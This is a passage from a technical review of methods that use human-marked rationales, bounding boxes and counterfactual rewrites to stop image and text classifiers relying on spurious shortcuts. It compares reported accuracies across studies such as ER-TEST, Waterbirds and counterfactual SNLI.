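Both penalties improve worst-group accuracy on all four datasets, but the size of the gain is uncertain on some of them. With the original penalty, worst-group accuracy varied between runs by about 20 percentage points on both the film reviews and the plants. It also lowered average accuracy on skin lesions by almost ten points. Ghitu and colleagues found that the penalty had made the network insensitive to the lesion as well as to the patches.

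Ghitu and colleagues also reduced the number of training examples with marks. The original penalty quickly lost its effect, but another of their versions, which calculates an upper limit on the gradient change, kept its worst-group accuracy on Decoy MNIST until no marks were left. That version scored 97.0% on average and 94.7% on the worst group in Decoy MNIST. They did not apply it to the film reviews or to the largest image collection they used.

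Other recent methods also try to improve the training signal. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) argues that the heat maps used by earlier methods can be too diffuse to guide training. Its method searches for a small region that changes the classifier's decision and builds new training images from it. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) uses similar attributions, but compares the selected regions with what people have said is acceptable evidence. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) guides image classifiers with language. When hair color revealed gender in the training set of celebrity photographs, its method improved classification by 22% for blond men and 70% for women who were not blond, two groups absent from that set.

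### Boxes on real photographs

Most of these datasets are small or artificial, and each study chose its own. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compared losses and attribution methods on two large collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO. The rationales were bounding boxes, which are much quicker to draw than exact outlines of the objects but include some background.

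They tested four losses. One penalizes attributions outside the box, as Ross and colleagues do. Another rewards attributions inside the box and ignores the rest. A third pushes the attributions to fill the box evenly, so the network also learns to highlight any background inside it. The fourth, their own Energy loss, maximizes the share of positive attributions that fall inside the box, wherever in the box they are. It gave the best compromise between this share and classification performance for every type of network they tried.

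The attribution method also mattered. B-cos networks, which are designed so that each pixel's contribution can be calculated faithfully, gave the best pixel-level results. With the Energy loss, 71.7% of a B-cos network's positive attributions fell inside the boxes and its F1 was 79.4%, compared with 55.8% and 69.0% for an ordinary network.

Training with boxes on just 25 photographs, 1% of the PASCAL VOC training set, raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points, while F1 fell by 0.3. Boxes on 10% of the photographs worked about as well as boxes on all of them. Making the boxes up to 50% larger hardly changed the results with the Energy loss but clearly worsened them with the loss that encourages even attributions.

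These gains are in the location of the network's attributions, and classification usually got slightly worse as attributions improved. Rao and colleagues expected this because the training and test photographs came from the same source. If bicycles usually appear with people in both sets, a network that ignores the people loses a useful clue. Some networks improved on both measures, with F1 rising by up to 1.4 points.

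The Waterbirds-100 experiment tested whether guidance helps when the clue fails, using composite pictures. In the training set, every land bird appears on land and every water bird on water, while in the test set each kind is equally likely to appear on either. With boxes on 1% of the training pictures, the Energy loss raised accuracy on water birds on land from 43.4% to 56.1%, and overall accuracy from 68.7% to 71.2%. The improvement is larger than the variation between runs. But with two possible answers, 56.1% is only slightly better than guessing, so the guided network must still have relied heavily on the background.

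### Shortcuts in the same pixels as the evidence

Marking a region works only if the shortcut and the real evidence are in different places. Rieger and colleagues gave each MNIST digit class its own color in the training images and inverted the colors in the test images. An ordinary network got 0.2% right, and so did one trained with the gradient penalty. A network trained with their own penalty, which discouraged it from using single pixels, got 31.0% right, well above the 10% expected from guessing but far below its accuracy on ordinary digits. They point out that a developer who knew about the problem could have solved it by converting the images to grayscale.

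The scenes with the gray cube come from CLEVR-Hans, a dataset that Stammer and colleagues built to study this case. Its three-class version has a second shortcut, a small sphere that is always metal in training, and neither shortcut holds in the test images. An ordinary image network scored 99.6% on held-out images with the shortcuts and 70.3% on those without. The researchers then trained the network's heat maps to match perfect outlines of the relevant objects. The heat maps improved, but accuracy on images without the shortcuts was only 70.8%.

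The network that first converts each scene into a table of objects and attributes did better. It scored 81.7% without feedback and 91.3% after the researchers gave it the true class rules as feedback on the table. More than half of the total improvement over the image network came from the table itself, which depends on a scene reader trained with labels for every object. The feedback was also unusually complete, since it named the correct attributes for every class. The differences were smaller in a version with seven classes, where outlines raised the image network's score from 84.5% to 89.3% and feedback on the table raised the other network's score from 91.0% to 95.0%.

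Stammer and colleagues also tried a single rule, that gray should never matter. Accuracy on the class with the gray cube rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the three classes are the same size, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. Overall scores varied by several points between runs, but the rule evidently removed one shortcut while making the classifier worse at the rest of the task.

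Concept bottlenecks offer some protection against shortcuts even if nobody marks them. Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, using a different kind of place for each species. They then shuffled the pairing for the test images, so that a species always shown against the sky in training might appear on grassland. A standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the independent and joint bottleneck models and 49.6% for the sequential one.

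The likely reason is that species share concepts. A robin and a cardinal may have the same wing color but different backgrounds, so the background predicts wing color poorly even though it identifies the species perfectly. The protection was partial, since a joint model misclassified only 19.9% of birds on their original backgrounds but more when the backgrounds changed. The bottleneck models were also trained on concept labels that the standard model lacked, and the experiment did not include a model that learned the concepts as a side task without basing its prediction on them. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra labels and not from the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

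### Comparison with methods that need no rationales

Another family of methods uses group labels, which record whether the bird in each photograph is on land or water without marking any region of the image. Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, uses these labels to minimize the loss on the group where it is highest. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer of a trained network, using a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group.

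*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) reports that Group DRO failed on the worst group when the network had fitted every training image perfectly. When the training loss is close to zero in every group, there is no worst group left to improve. Group DRO worked much better with strong regularization or early stopping, which keep the network from memorizing the few examples where the shortcut fails. The gradient penalty does not have this problem, because it can be large even on an example that the model classifies correctly and confidently.

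Group methods also need examples that break the shortcut. Waterbirds-100 has no water birds on land in its training or validation pictures, so group methods have nothing to rebalance, while a box around the bird still provides information. When such examples exist, group labels may take less work to collect than boxes. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) notes that Group DRO requires group labels on both training and validation data. Several methods train without group labels but still use them on validation data to choose settings. To assign these labels, a developer must know what the shortcut is.

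*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares explanation-based methods with Group DRO and last-layer retraining on the same image benchmarks, with little data and very strong shortcuts. The explanation-based methods generally did better. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds generated counterfactual images to the training set, was the most consistent.

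This result has several limitations. Bender helped invent the winning method. Delzer and Bender applied Group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, although developers normally use it from the start. None of the three explanation-based methods they tested relies on regions marked by people. Two of them need group labels to find a direction inside the network that corresponds to the shortcut. The study therefore supports using explanations to correct a model, but doesn't show how penalties based on human rationales compare with group methods.

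Delzer and Bender also found a problem that affects both families. When the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, very few validation examples break it, and choosing settings on so few examples was unreliable. Many earlier studies had validation sets with plenty of such examples, which makes any method look easier to use than it would be in practice. When Delzer and Bender replaced true group labels with labels from a tool that clusters heat maps, the tool worked poorly on complex features and very small groups.

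*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) tests a method that edits images and needs neither rationales nor group labels. A vision model describes how the pictures a classifier gets wrong differ from those it gets right with confidence. A language model uses these differences to suggest possible shortcuts, and a program edits each one in the images to see whether the classifier's output changes. When Alavi supplied a library of edits that already included the right ones, the method beat every group-label method in the comparison on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a similar dataset with cars. When the method had to generate its own edits, it improved on ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits.

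### Shortcuts that nobody has marked

Experiments with planted shortcuts can show that a method removes a feature someone has already identified and located. This result matters because an ordinary network fails on the same data, and it was not obvious that penalizing gradients would change a network's behavior. In most of these studies, though, the people who planted or discovered the shortcut also marked where it was. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that most work on explanation-based regularization assumes full human annotations of the shortcut. Developers of a real classifier may not know that a shortcut exists. People may not even be able to see it in the data, as *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* points out.

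Real data usually contain several shortcuts, and removing one can make a model worse on some examples. Alavi analyzes this in a simple linear model, where the real evidence and each shortcut have a strength. The classifier adds the strengths of the features that point to the correct label, subtracts those that point to the wrong one, and is right if the total is positive. Suppose the bird has strength 1, the background 1.5 and a watermark 0.8. On a picture with a misleading background and a helpful watermark, the total is 1 − 1.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, so the classifier is right. If training removes its reliance on the watermark, the total becomes −0.5 and the classifier is wrong.

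The watermark had been compensating for the background. If training instead removes reliance on the background, the bird outweighs the watermark and every group is classified correctly, even though one shortcut remains. In this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy for a particular group. Alavi's experiments with deep networks showed the same pattern. A study with a single planted shortcut cannot reveal this effect.

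Developers may not know which rule is right, and they cannot determine it from the training data alone. For such cases, Ross and colleagues propose searching for several rules and letting an expert choose among them. They train a network normally, then find the features in each example whose gradients are at least 67% as large as the largest one. They mark these features as irrelevant, train a new network, and repeat, marking more features each time. The search ends when accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing.

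On the images with colored corners, the first network used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third did no better than guessing, as it should have, because the data contain only two rules. On Iris-Cancer, the first network relied on the flowers, and later ones had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition restored test accuracy to the level for ordinary digits.

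With the search, an expert chooses between trained models instead of marking examples, but still has to recognize a good reason. The search works best when the first network relies almost entirely on the shortcut. If a network uses both the shortcut and the real evidence, the search penalizes the next one for using either. The method also has no natural way to separate color from shape in the same pixels. On newsgroup posts, where Ross and colleagues had planted no shortcut, the networks continued to fit the training data, but their test accuracy was unstable. On Decoy MNIST, the last networks in the series began using the gray squares again.

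## Tests on datasets the classifier never saw

A developer who trains a classifier on film reviews and then uses it on restaurant reviews has no planted shortcut to check. Testing on a second dataset that other people collected is closer to this situation than testing with a planted shortcut. It measures how much accuracy the classifier keeps on the new data, but it cannot identify the shortcut that caused a drop in accuracy.

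Whether a method seems to help depends on what researchers compare it with. Suppose a team pays people to rewrite 1,000 labeled reviews, giving it 2,000 training examples. Comparing the new classifier with one trained on the original 1,000 reviews shows whether the rewrites add anything. Comparing it with one trained on 2,000 ordinary reviews shows whether a rewrite helps more than another ordinary review. To find out whether rewriting is worth the money, the team has to compare it with a classifier trained on as many ordinary reviews as the same budget would have bought. A method can do better in one of these comparisons and worse in another, which partly explains why published results conflict.

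### Eighteen penalties on unseen reviews

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi and colleagues trained BigBird, a transformer that can process long texts, to classify sentiment on SST, which contains short film review extracts annotated with human rationales. They tested it on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and long film reviews. For natural language inference, they trained on e-SNLI, whose sentence pairs come with human explanations, and tested on MNLI, which covers a wider range of texts.

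They combined three attribution methods with six agreement criteria to get 18 versions of the penalty, and trained each version from three random starts. The attribution methods were input times gradient, top-layer attention, and an extractor network that learned to produce rationales. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the three runs for training on labels alone and for four of the penalties. The MNLI column shows macro F1 (the average F1 across the three classes), and the other columns show accuracy.

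| Training method | SST (training source) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 ± 0.8 | 90.7 ± 1.4 | 92.1 ± 2.7 | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 46.2 ± 4.4 |
| Input times gradient, absolute error | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 92.0 ± 0.3 | 94.6 ± 0.3 | 95.5 ± 1.3 | 52.4 ± 4.5 |
| Input times gradient, order loss | 94.4 ± 0.1 | 89.5 ± 2.7 | 88.0 ± 6.4 | 84.5 ± 10.2 | 55.3 ± 3.6 |
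| Attention, KL divergence | 94.3 ± 0.7 | 91.4 ± 0.7 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 96.7 ± 0.8 | 49.7 ± 2.5 |
| Learned extractor, binary cross-entropy | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 86.4 ± 3.6 | 83.6 ± 6.4 | 74.7 ± 14.5 | 40.9 ± 1.2 |

On SST, all 18 penalties scored between 93.8% and 94.9%, about the same as training on labels alone. On long film reviews, they ranged from 74.7% to 96.7%. A developer who had only held-out data from the training source could hardly have distinguished the best penalty from one that lowered the score on long reviews by 15 points. Success on one task also didn't predict success on the other. Input times gradient with order loss gave the best result on MNLI but one of the worst on long film reviews.

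The extractor did badly in many combinations, possibly because Joshi and colleagues had not trained it to be faithful. For sentiment, input times gradient with absolute error did slightly better than the other combinations on validation data from SST, and it also did well on the unseen reviews. Its 95.5% on long film reviews is a fairer estimate of what a developer would have obtained than the best of the 18 scores.

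Even that estimate depends on an unstable baseline. Two runs at 93.8% and one at 82.0% would give almost exactly the baseline's mean and spread on long film reviews, so the penalty may have prevented an occasional bad run without improving a typical one. Joshi and colleagues describe many of the gains as statistically significant, but their published figures do not support this for the unseen reviews. With three runs per model, their one-sided test requires a statistic of at least 2.1, and the means and standard deviations give at most about 1.7 for any penalty on any of the three datasets. The best gain on MNLI passes, at 2.8, although it is the largest of 18.

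The pattern across penalties is stronger evidence than any single comparison. With attention as the attribution method, all six criteria scored between 94.8% and 96.7% on long film reviews, and none had a standard deviation above about 2 points. Eighteen good runs would be unlikely if the penalty did nothing, but all six criteria are compared with the same three baseline runs.

Results on contrast sets were similar for sentiment. On edited film reviews from another collection, consistency (the share of sets of related examples that a model gets entirely right) rose from 73.9% with labels alone to 81.8% with attention and binary cross-entropy. The extractor with the same criterion scored 29.3%, with a standard deviation of 33 points. For inference, the best penalty raised accuracy on the edited examples from 43.7% to 56.4%, but consistency only from 16.8% to 18.9%.

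On functional tests, input times gradient lowered the average failure rate in both tasks, the extractor raised it, and attention gave mixed results. A model that did well on one ability, such as vocabulary, often did poorly on another, such as handling names.

### Word lists and partial annotation

Joshi and colleagues also replaced the marks on individual reviews with two published lists of sentiment words. With input times gradient and absolute error, accuracy on long film reviews was 95.8% with the lists and 95.5% with the individual marks. With attention and absolute error, it was 94.3% with the lists and 96.2% with the individual marks. Consistency on the contrast set was 83.5% with the lists for both attribution methods, about two points higher than with the individual marks.

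The more general signal from a word list may suit new reviews, but the lists did less well on functional tests. Only one of the combinations that used them had a lower average failure rate on those tests than training on labels alone. Word lists are also well suited to sentiment, because many words express praise or complaint almost wherever they occur. In inference, the label depends on how two sentences relate, and few words indicate the same label in every pair.

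Marking every example may not be necessary. In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues used rationales for 5%, 15% or 50% of the training set and compared five ways of choosing the examples. The best was to choose those on which an ordinary model's highest attribution scores were lowest, meaning that no word stood out.

| Share of examples with rationales | Long film reviews, chosen by low attribution | Long film reviews, chosen at random |
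|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.5 ± 1.5 | 92.4 ± 2.5 |
| 15% | 95.3 ± 1.3 | 86.2 ± 2.9 |
| 50% | 93.5 ± 0.9 | 89.8 ± 5.7 |

With rationales for every example, accuracy was 95.5%. Oddly, annotating 5% of examples worked better than annotating 50%. The same happened on Amazon and Yelp with most ways of choosing examples, and Joshi and colleagues don't explain why. Noise could explain some of this, but in several cases accuracy on SST itself also fell at 50%, which suggests that training had gone wrong. When they annotated the half of the examples on which an ordinary model was least confident in the correct label, accuracy fell to 87.1% on SST and 77.7% on Yelp. Partial annotation didn't help on functional tests either, where no share below 100% beat training on labels alone.

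These experiments add rationales to a fixed set of labeled examples, so they do not show whether labeling more examples would have been a better use of the same effort. Joshi and colleagues examine that question in a separate comparison of annotation time, in which rationales do better when time is short.

### The same transfer with 25 random starts

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) found a smaller but more reliable effect, using many more runs. In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, they trained BERT on all 550,152 examples in e-SNLI, with 25 random starts for each method. They built a target for the attention weights from the words people had highlighted and the words in their written explanations. A squared-error penalty pulled the top layer's attention toward this target. The penalty worked best when applied to only three of the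 layer's twelve attention heads (parallel attention calculations), presumably because the others serve different functions.

| Test set | Labels only | With attention penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (training source) | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| SNLI examples that a model reading only the hypothesis gets wrong | 79.4 | 80.2 |
| MNLI, average of two parts | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| HANS | 56.8 | 58.4 |
| ANLI | 31.8 | 31.4 |

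HANS contains examples on which simple rules about sentence structure fail. People wrote ANLI's examples to be difficult for models, and both classifiers scored below the 33% expected on it from guessing among three labels. The improvements in the first three rows remained significant after a correction for testing several datasets, but the improvement on HANS did not.

To test whether any constraint on attention would have helped, Stacey and colleagues shuffled the attention target among the words of each sentence. Accuracy on MNLI fell to 71.4%, a point below training on labels alone. The 0.9-point gain with the unshuffled target therefore depends on which words people chose.

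The jump from 46.2 to 55.3 in *ER-TEST* started from a low score. Stacey and colleagues also trained on e-SNLI and tested on MNLI, but their ordinary BERT reached 72.4%, far above the best penalized model in *ER-TEST*. Macro F1 and accuracy differ somewhat, but not by enough to explain that gap when the classes are of similar size. The ordinary model in *ER-TEST* scored only 76.2 even on e-SNLI itself. A penalty may help a weak model much more than one that has already learned the task well.

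Small effects like this one are easy to miss, or to see where none exist, when results vary widely between runs. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) required more than 700 trained models, largely because robustness varied so much with the random start. Ferreira and colleagues tested explanation regularization with 15 random starts and found no reliable improvement on unseen data.

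### When human marks help

The benefit also varies with the task and the model. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* applied an attention penalty to BERT and three other models with 125 to 160 million parameters, on 14 versions of six tasks. The penalty improved the average score over three runs in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task version, about as many as one would expect if it had no effect overall.

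One of those tasks tested transfer directly. The models had to decide whether a sentence contained an argument, on topics such as the minimum wage. The penalty raised BERT's F1 by 1% when the training and test topics were the same and by 14% when they differed, which removed most of the gap between the two settings. We would expect this if BERT had been relying on words tied to particular topics. But the two models that read text only from left to right gained nothing in either setting.

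Human rationales can also teach a model to select text that looks relevant but isn't. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) added distracting sentences to test examples instead of moving to a new dataset. For example, they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to a passage the model had to use to check the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married. They compared ordinary BERT classifiers with models that first select whole sentences and then predict from only those sentences.

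| Model | Fact checking, before and after | Reading comprehension, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 90.7 → 77.9 | 70.7 → 63.0 |
| Select-then-predict, no human rationales | 87.8 → 82.6 | 65.4 → 63.6 |
| Select-then-predict, human rationales | 90.2 → 81.4 | 68.7 → 63.7 |

Human rationales made the select-then-predict model more accurate on clean text, but once a distraction was added, accuracy was nearly the same with and without them. The model with rationales was therefore less robust when measured by the drop in accuracy, but most of the difference comes from its higher starting accuracy.

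This happened because the extractor trained on human rationales had become better at finding sentences about the claim, and the distraction looked like one. On the fact-checking task, with the distraction at the start of the passage, it selected both the real evidence and the distraction in 77% of examples, compared with 34% for the other extractor. Chen and colleagues then added two random Wikipedia sentences to each training passage and penalized the extractor for selecting them. The drop for the model with human rationales shrank from 8.8 points to 3.9, even though the random sentences were nothing like the distractions in the test.

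Failing to mark relevant words does more harm than marking irrelevant ones. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, tested this on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, using only test data from the same source as the training data. BERT answered 68% of the questions correctly from the full passage and 74% from only the sentences people had marked. The advantage disappeared once the researchers removed about 40% of the marked words. Adding an equal number of irrelevant words did much less harm.

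Standard supervision on rationales ignores this difference. When Carton and colleagues tested it on MultiRC, a select-then-predict model scored 67.0%, slightly below ordinary BERT at 68.1%. They then penalized missed words more heavily, selected whole sentences, and tagged unselected words as unimportant instead of hiding them. The best of 72 settings reached 71.2%. The best setting beat BERT by about one point on a fact-checking dataset and by 0.4 points on e-SNLI, where the gain was not significant. Some of these gains are due to luck in choosing the best of many settings, but on MultiRC each of the three changes also helped on average.

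### Revised reviews and other review sites

In early work on rewritten examples, Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on 1,707 original film reviews and tested them on other originals and on reviews revised to give the opposite verdict. An LSTM, a recurrent network trained from scratch, scored 79.3% on the originals and 55.7% on the revisions. A linear support vector machine fell from 80.0% to 51.0%, about the level of guessing. An LSTM trained only on revisions showed the reverse pattern, scoring 89.1% on revisions and 62.5% on originals.

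BERT fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. It had already learned from a large amount of other text, where the shortcuts in film reviews may not have worked.

Training on originals and revisions together raised accuracy on revisions to 92.0% for the LSTM and 95.1% for BERT. Doubling the number of originals instead gave only 59.6% and 86.1%. On original reviews, though, BERT scored 90.2% with the doubled originals and 88.5% with the combined set, so reducing reliance on shortcuts slightly reduced accuracy on the training source.

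High scores on revisions are weak evidence of robustness, because the training and test revisions came from the same pool of editors following the same instructions. A model may have partly learned how these editors change a review. The tests on other sites avoid this problem. Each comparison below uses the same total number of training reviews, about 3,400.

| Test data | LSTM, originals only | LSTM, with revisions | BERT, originals only | BERT, with revisions |
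|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 65.9 | 82.7 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter | 55.3 | 68.7 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp | 78.0 | 86.2 | 85.3 | 89.4 |

Across all five classifiers and three sites, the revisions helped in 14 of 15 comparisons, and the exception was a difference of less than one point. Kaushik and colleagues don't report how much the results varied across random starts, but chance is unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. Training on revised film reviews therefore worked better than training on the same number of ordinary ones for classifying sentiment on other sites. The comparison does not equalize budgets, and it stops at a few thousand reviews, although the film collection alone contains 50,000.

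For natural language inference, the same paper tested only on SNLI and on its own revisions. On pairs with a revised premise, BERT scored 64.6% after training on 8,300 original and revised examples, 44.6% after training on 8,300 ordinary examples, and 54.3% after training on all 500,000 ordinary examples. On ordinary SNLI pairs, however, it scored 73.5% with the mixed training set and 77.8% with the same number of ordinary examples. These results don't show which training set would do better on sentence pairs from a different source.

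### Ordinary examples for the same number or the same money

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran that test on MNLI in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa, a model like BERT that learned from more text, on three sets of examples. The first was the 1,700 original examples that Kaushik and colleagues had given to their editors. The second combined those originals with their revisions, for a total of 8,300 examples. The third was 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. They drew this third set five times and did 20 training runs each time.

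Adding the revisions to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy on MNLI, but the 8,300 ordinary examples improved it just as much. Without the second comparison, the improvement in generalization would have seemed to come from the rewriting rather than from having more data.

One partial explanation is that the revised set had less varied language than the ordinary set. It contained about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with about 60,200 in the ordinary set and about 21,500 in the originals alone. A minimal edit keeps most of the original sentence, so each revision adds less new language than a new example does.

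Training on the revisions hurt performance on one diagnostic test, which adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis without changing the correct label. In SNLI, words such as "no" and "not" are common in hypotheses that contradict the premise, so a model that relies on them makes mistakes on this test. The model trained with revisions did worse than the one trained on ordinary examples. It also did worse than the one trained on the 1,700 originals alone, despite having more training data.

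Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) examine cost in *More Bang for Your Buck*. They started from BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and asked crowd workers to change up to four words of a question so that the answer flipped. Workers kept editing until a trained RoBERTa model had low confidence in the correct answer. Other workers then checked the answers. The resulting dataset has about 17,000 questions based on 4,000 originals.

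Let a new question cost 1 unit and an edited one cost r. A group with one original and c − 1 edits costs 1 + (c − 1)r, so a budget b pays for

C = b / (1 + (c − 1)r)

groups. With a budget of 1,500 and groups of four, edits that cost as much as new questions give 375 groups and 1,500 questions in total. If an edit costs 60% as much, the budget pays for about 536 groups and 2,143 questions. If it costs a third as much, it pays for 750 groups and 3,000 questions.

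When edits cost as much as new questions, training on groups of four was about as good as training on 1,500 separate questions. When an edit cost 60% as much as a new question, the model trained on groups did 9% better on expert-edited questions and 4.5% better on yes-or-no questions from MultiRC. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edit and estimated that a new question might cost $0.60, which would make the advantage slightly larger.

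The two test sets had only 339 and 260 questions, so the size of these gains is uncertain. The argument also relies on the price estimate. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which crowd workers took about as long to edit an inference example as to write a new one. On that assumption, they see no obvious value in paying for edits as training data. The two studies largely agree that an edited question or sentence pair was worth about as much as a new one.

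### Training on one kind of edit

Joshi and He (Nitish Joshi, not the Brihi Joshi of *ER-TEST*) tried to explain why rewriting helps in some studies but not others. In their linear model, a classifier learns to ignore any evidence that editors leave unchanged. If real classifiers do the same, training on one kind of edit should hurt performance on other kinds.

They sorted the revisions of SNLI into types, including insertions, deletions, changes to number words, changes to negation, swaps of single words and swaps of short phrases. For each of the three largest types, they trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and their 700 revisions. The control was a RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. The table shows mean accuracy over five random starts.

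| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase swaps | Number words | Negation | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase swaps | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

The model trained on insertions gained 4 points on other insertions but lost 14 on negation. The model trained on word swaps did worse than the control on every type except its own. Phrase swaps are a broader category that overlaps with the others, and training on them hurt performance the least.

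On BoolQ, training with word swaps improved accuracy on every type of edit, including number words, where it rose from 61.0% to 70.8%. Only 683 of the 9,427 training questions were edits, because a model trained on edits alone did no better than guessing. The ordinary questions probably kept the classifier using evidence that the edits didn't change. Kaushik and colleagues' largest experiment fits this explanation, since adding 1,707 revisions to 19,000 original reviews raised BERT's accuracy on revisions from 88.3% to 93.9%, while its accuracy on originals stayed at 93.2%.

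If narrow edits are the problem, more varied ones should help. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added one type of edit at a time, and accuracy on MNLI rose as the variety increased. Collecting more edits of the usual kind did not have the same effect. Below about 2,000 examples, training on revised data gave better results on MNLI than training on the same amount of ordinary data. Beyond that, ordinary data caught up and then did better, apparently because new ordinary examples kept adding kinds of evidence while editors repeated the same kinds of changes. When the training data came from BoolQ, adding more edits eventually lowered the score on MultiRC.

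Repeated edits also explain Huang and colleagues' result on negation. Inserting "not" is an easy way to make a hypothesis contradict its premise, and many editors did so. Most of the original hypotheses with a negation word were already contradictions, and the revisions increased that share, strengthening a shortcut they should have weakened. On the test with "and false is not true", the model trained with revisions scored 49.6% and the control 57.5%. On real MNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, it scored 55.7% and the control 63.3%.

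The film reviews may have avoided this problem because they are long and their editors reversed the verdicts in many different ways. A short hypothesis gives an editor fewer options. This would explain why results improved in sentiment but not in inference, even though both comparisons controlled for size. However, no experiment has varied text length while holding everything else constant.

### Stronger models and machine-written rewrites

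Differences between the models may also explain part of the disagreement. Joshi and He trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same inference data and tested both on MNLI. BERT scored 60.2% with revisions and 59.7% with ordinary examples, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% and 73.8%, respectively. In Kaushik and colleagues' tests on Amazon reviews, revisions added 16.8 points to the LSTM's score and 5.1 to BERT's. Stacey and colleagues found that human explanations added 0.4 points on SNLI with BERT and 0.1 with DeBERTa, a stronger model.

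A better model has less room for improvement, and it may already know much of what the human information would have taught it. Those reasons could explain a smaller gain but not RoBERTa's loss of almost four points, which most likely happened because the revisions led it to rely less on evidence it would otherwise have used. All of these models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the trend suggests that today's models would benefit less, but it doesn't measure their benefit.

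Language models now write edits too, which makes each edit cheaper and changes the comparison that Khashabi and colleagues made. An edit that costs almost nothing can be worth using even if it helps less than a new human-labeled example. When they treated edits as free and started with 1,000 original questions, accuracy on BoolQ and on the expert-edited questions rose steadily as they added up to three edits per question. However, people wrote those edits, and human workers had checked every answer.

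Developers who use machine-written rewrites usually filter them with a model. *COFFEQA* (2026) describes DISCO, in which a large language model produces the rewrites, a second model trained for the task discards bad ones, and a smaller model trains on the rest. The DISCO experiments concentrated on natural language inference, where the possible labels are fixed in advance. Other groups have used machine-written rewrites to train small question-answering models and networks that detect vulnerabilities in code.

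*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) trained classifiers on machine-written rewrites and tested them on rewrites made by people, so the models could not succeed just by learning one writer's habits. On SIB200, a collection of sentences sorted by topic in many languages, adding the machine-written rewrites generally improved accuracy in every language tested. But the control model was trained on fewer examples because it did not get the rewrites, so the gain may come from having more training data, as it did for Huang and colleagues.

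An experiment on a much larger classifier has the same limitation. *Macro* (2026) trained Gemma3-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, on original examples in several languages, with and without machine-written rewrites. It added at most one rewrite per example and kept only rewrites that a model gave the intended label. The experiment is useful for choosing among three ways of producing rewrites, because it holds everything else the same. But the test examples come from the original dataset, so even a clear gain on them would not show that the rewrites had made the model more robust.

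## Checks on what the trained models rely on

A classifier trained with reasons marked by people may do better on new data without relying on those reasons. Almost any change to training affects how well a model transfers, even one that contains no information about why the labels are correct. To find out whether a gain came from relying on better reasons, researchers examine the trained model with independent tools or repeat the training with deliberately wrong marks.

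### Attributions the penalty did not train

Ferreira and colleagues examined sentiment classifiers like those that had seemed to improve in *ER-TEST*. They trained a transformer on SST with 15 random starts per method, penalizing one of three attributions: top-layer attention, attention rollout or input times gradient. They then measured agreement with the rationales using attribution methods not used in training. One of these, DecompX, tracks each input word's contribution through every component of the network. If the penalty had made the model rely more on the marked words, agreement measured with DecompX should have risen too.

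The table gives agreement as the percent chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so random scores would give 50. The last three columns show macro F1. In the "forced" rows, the researchers required the penalized attribution to match the rationales about as closely as possible.

| Training method | Agreement of the penalized attribution | Agreement of DecompX | SST (training source) | Long film reviews | Yelp |
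|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | – | 57.5 | 94.4 ± 0.5 | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 94.4 ± 1.0 |
| Attention | 35.6 → 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 ± 0.7 | 93.1 ± 2.4 | 95.1 ± 0.4 |
| Rollout | 27.9 → 28.7 | 57.4 | 94.1 ± 0.8 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 94.8 ± 0.7 |
| Input times gradient | 50.7 → 53.8 | 57.6 | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 91.1 ± 3.4 | 94.7 ± 0.5 |
| Attention, forced | 35.6 → 87.6 | 56.8 | 94.5 ± 0.5 | 90.6 ± 4.8 | 94.5 ± 1.3 |
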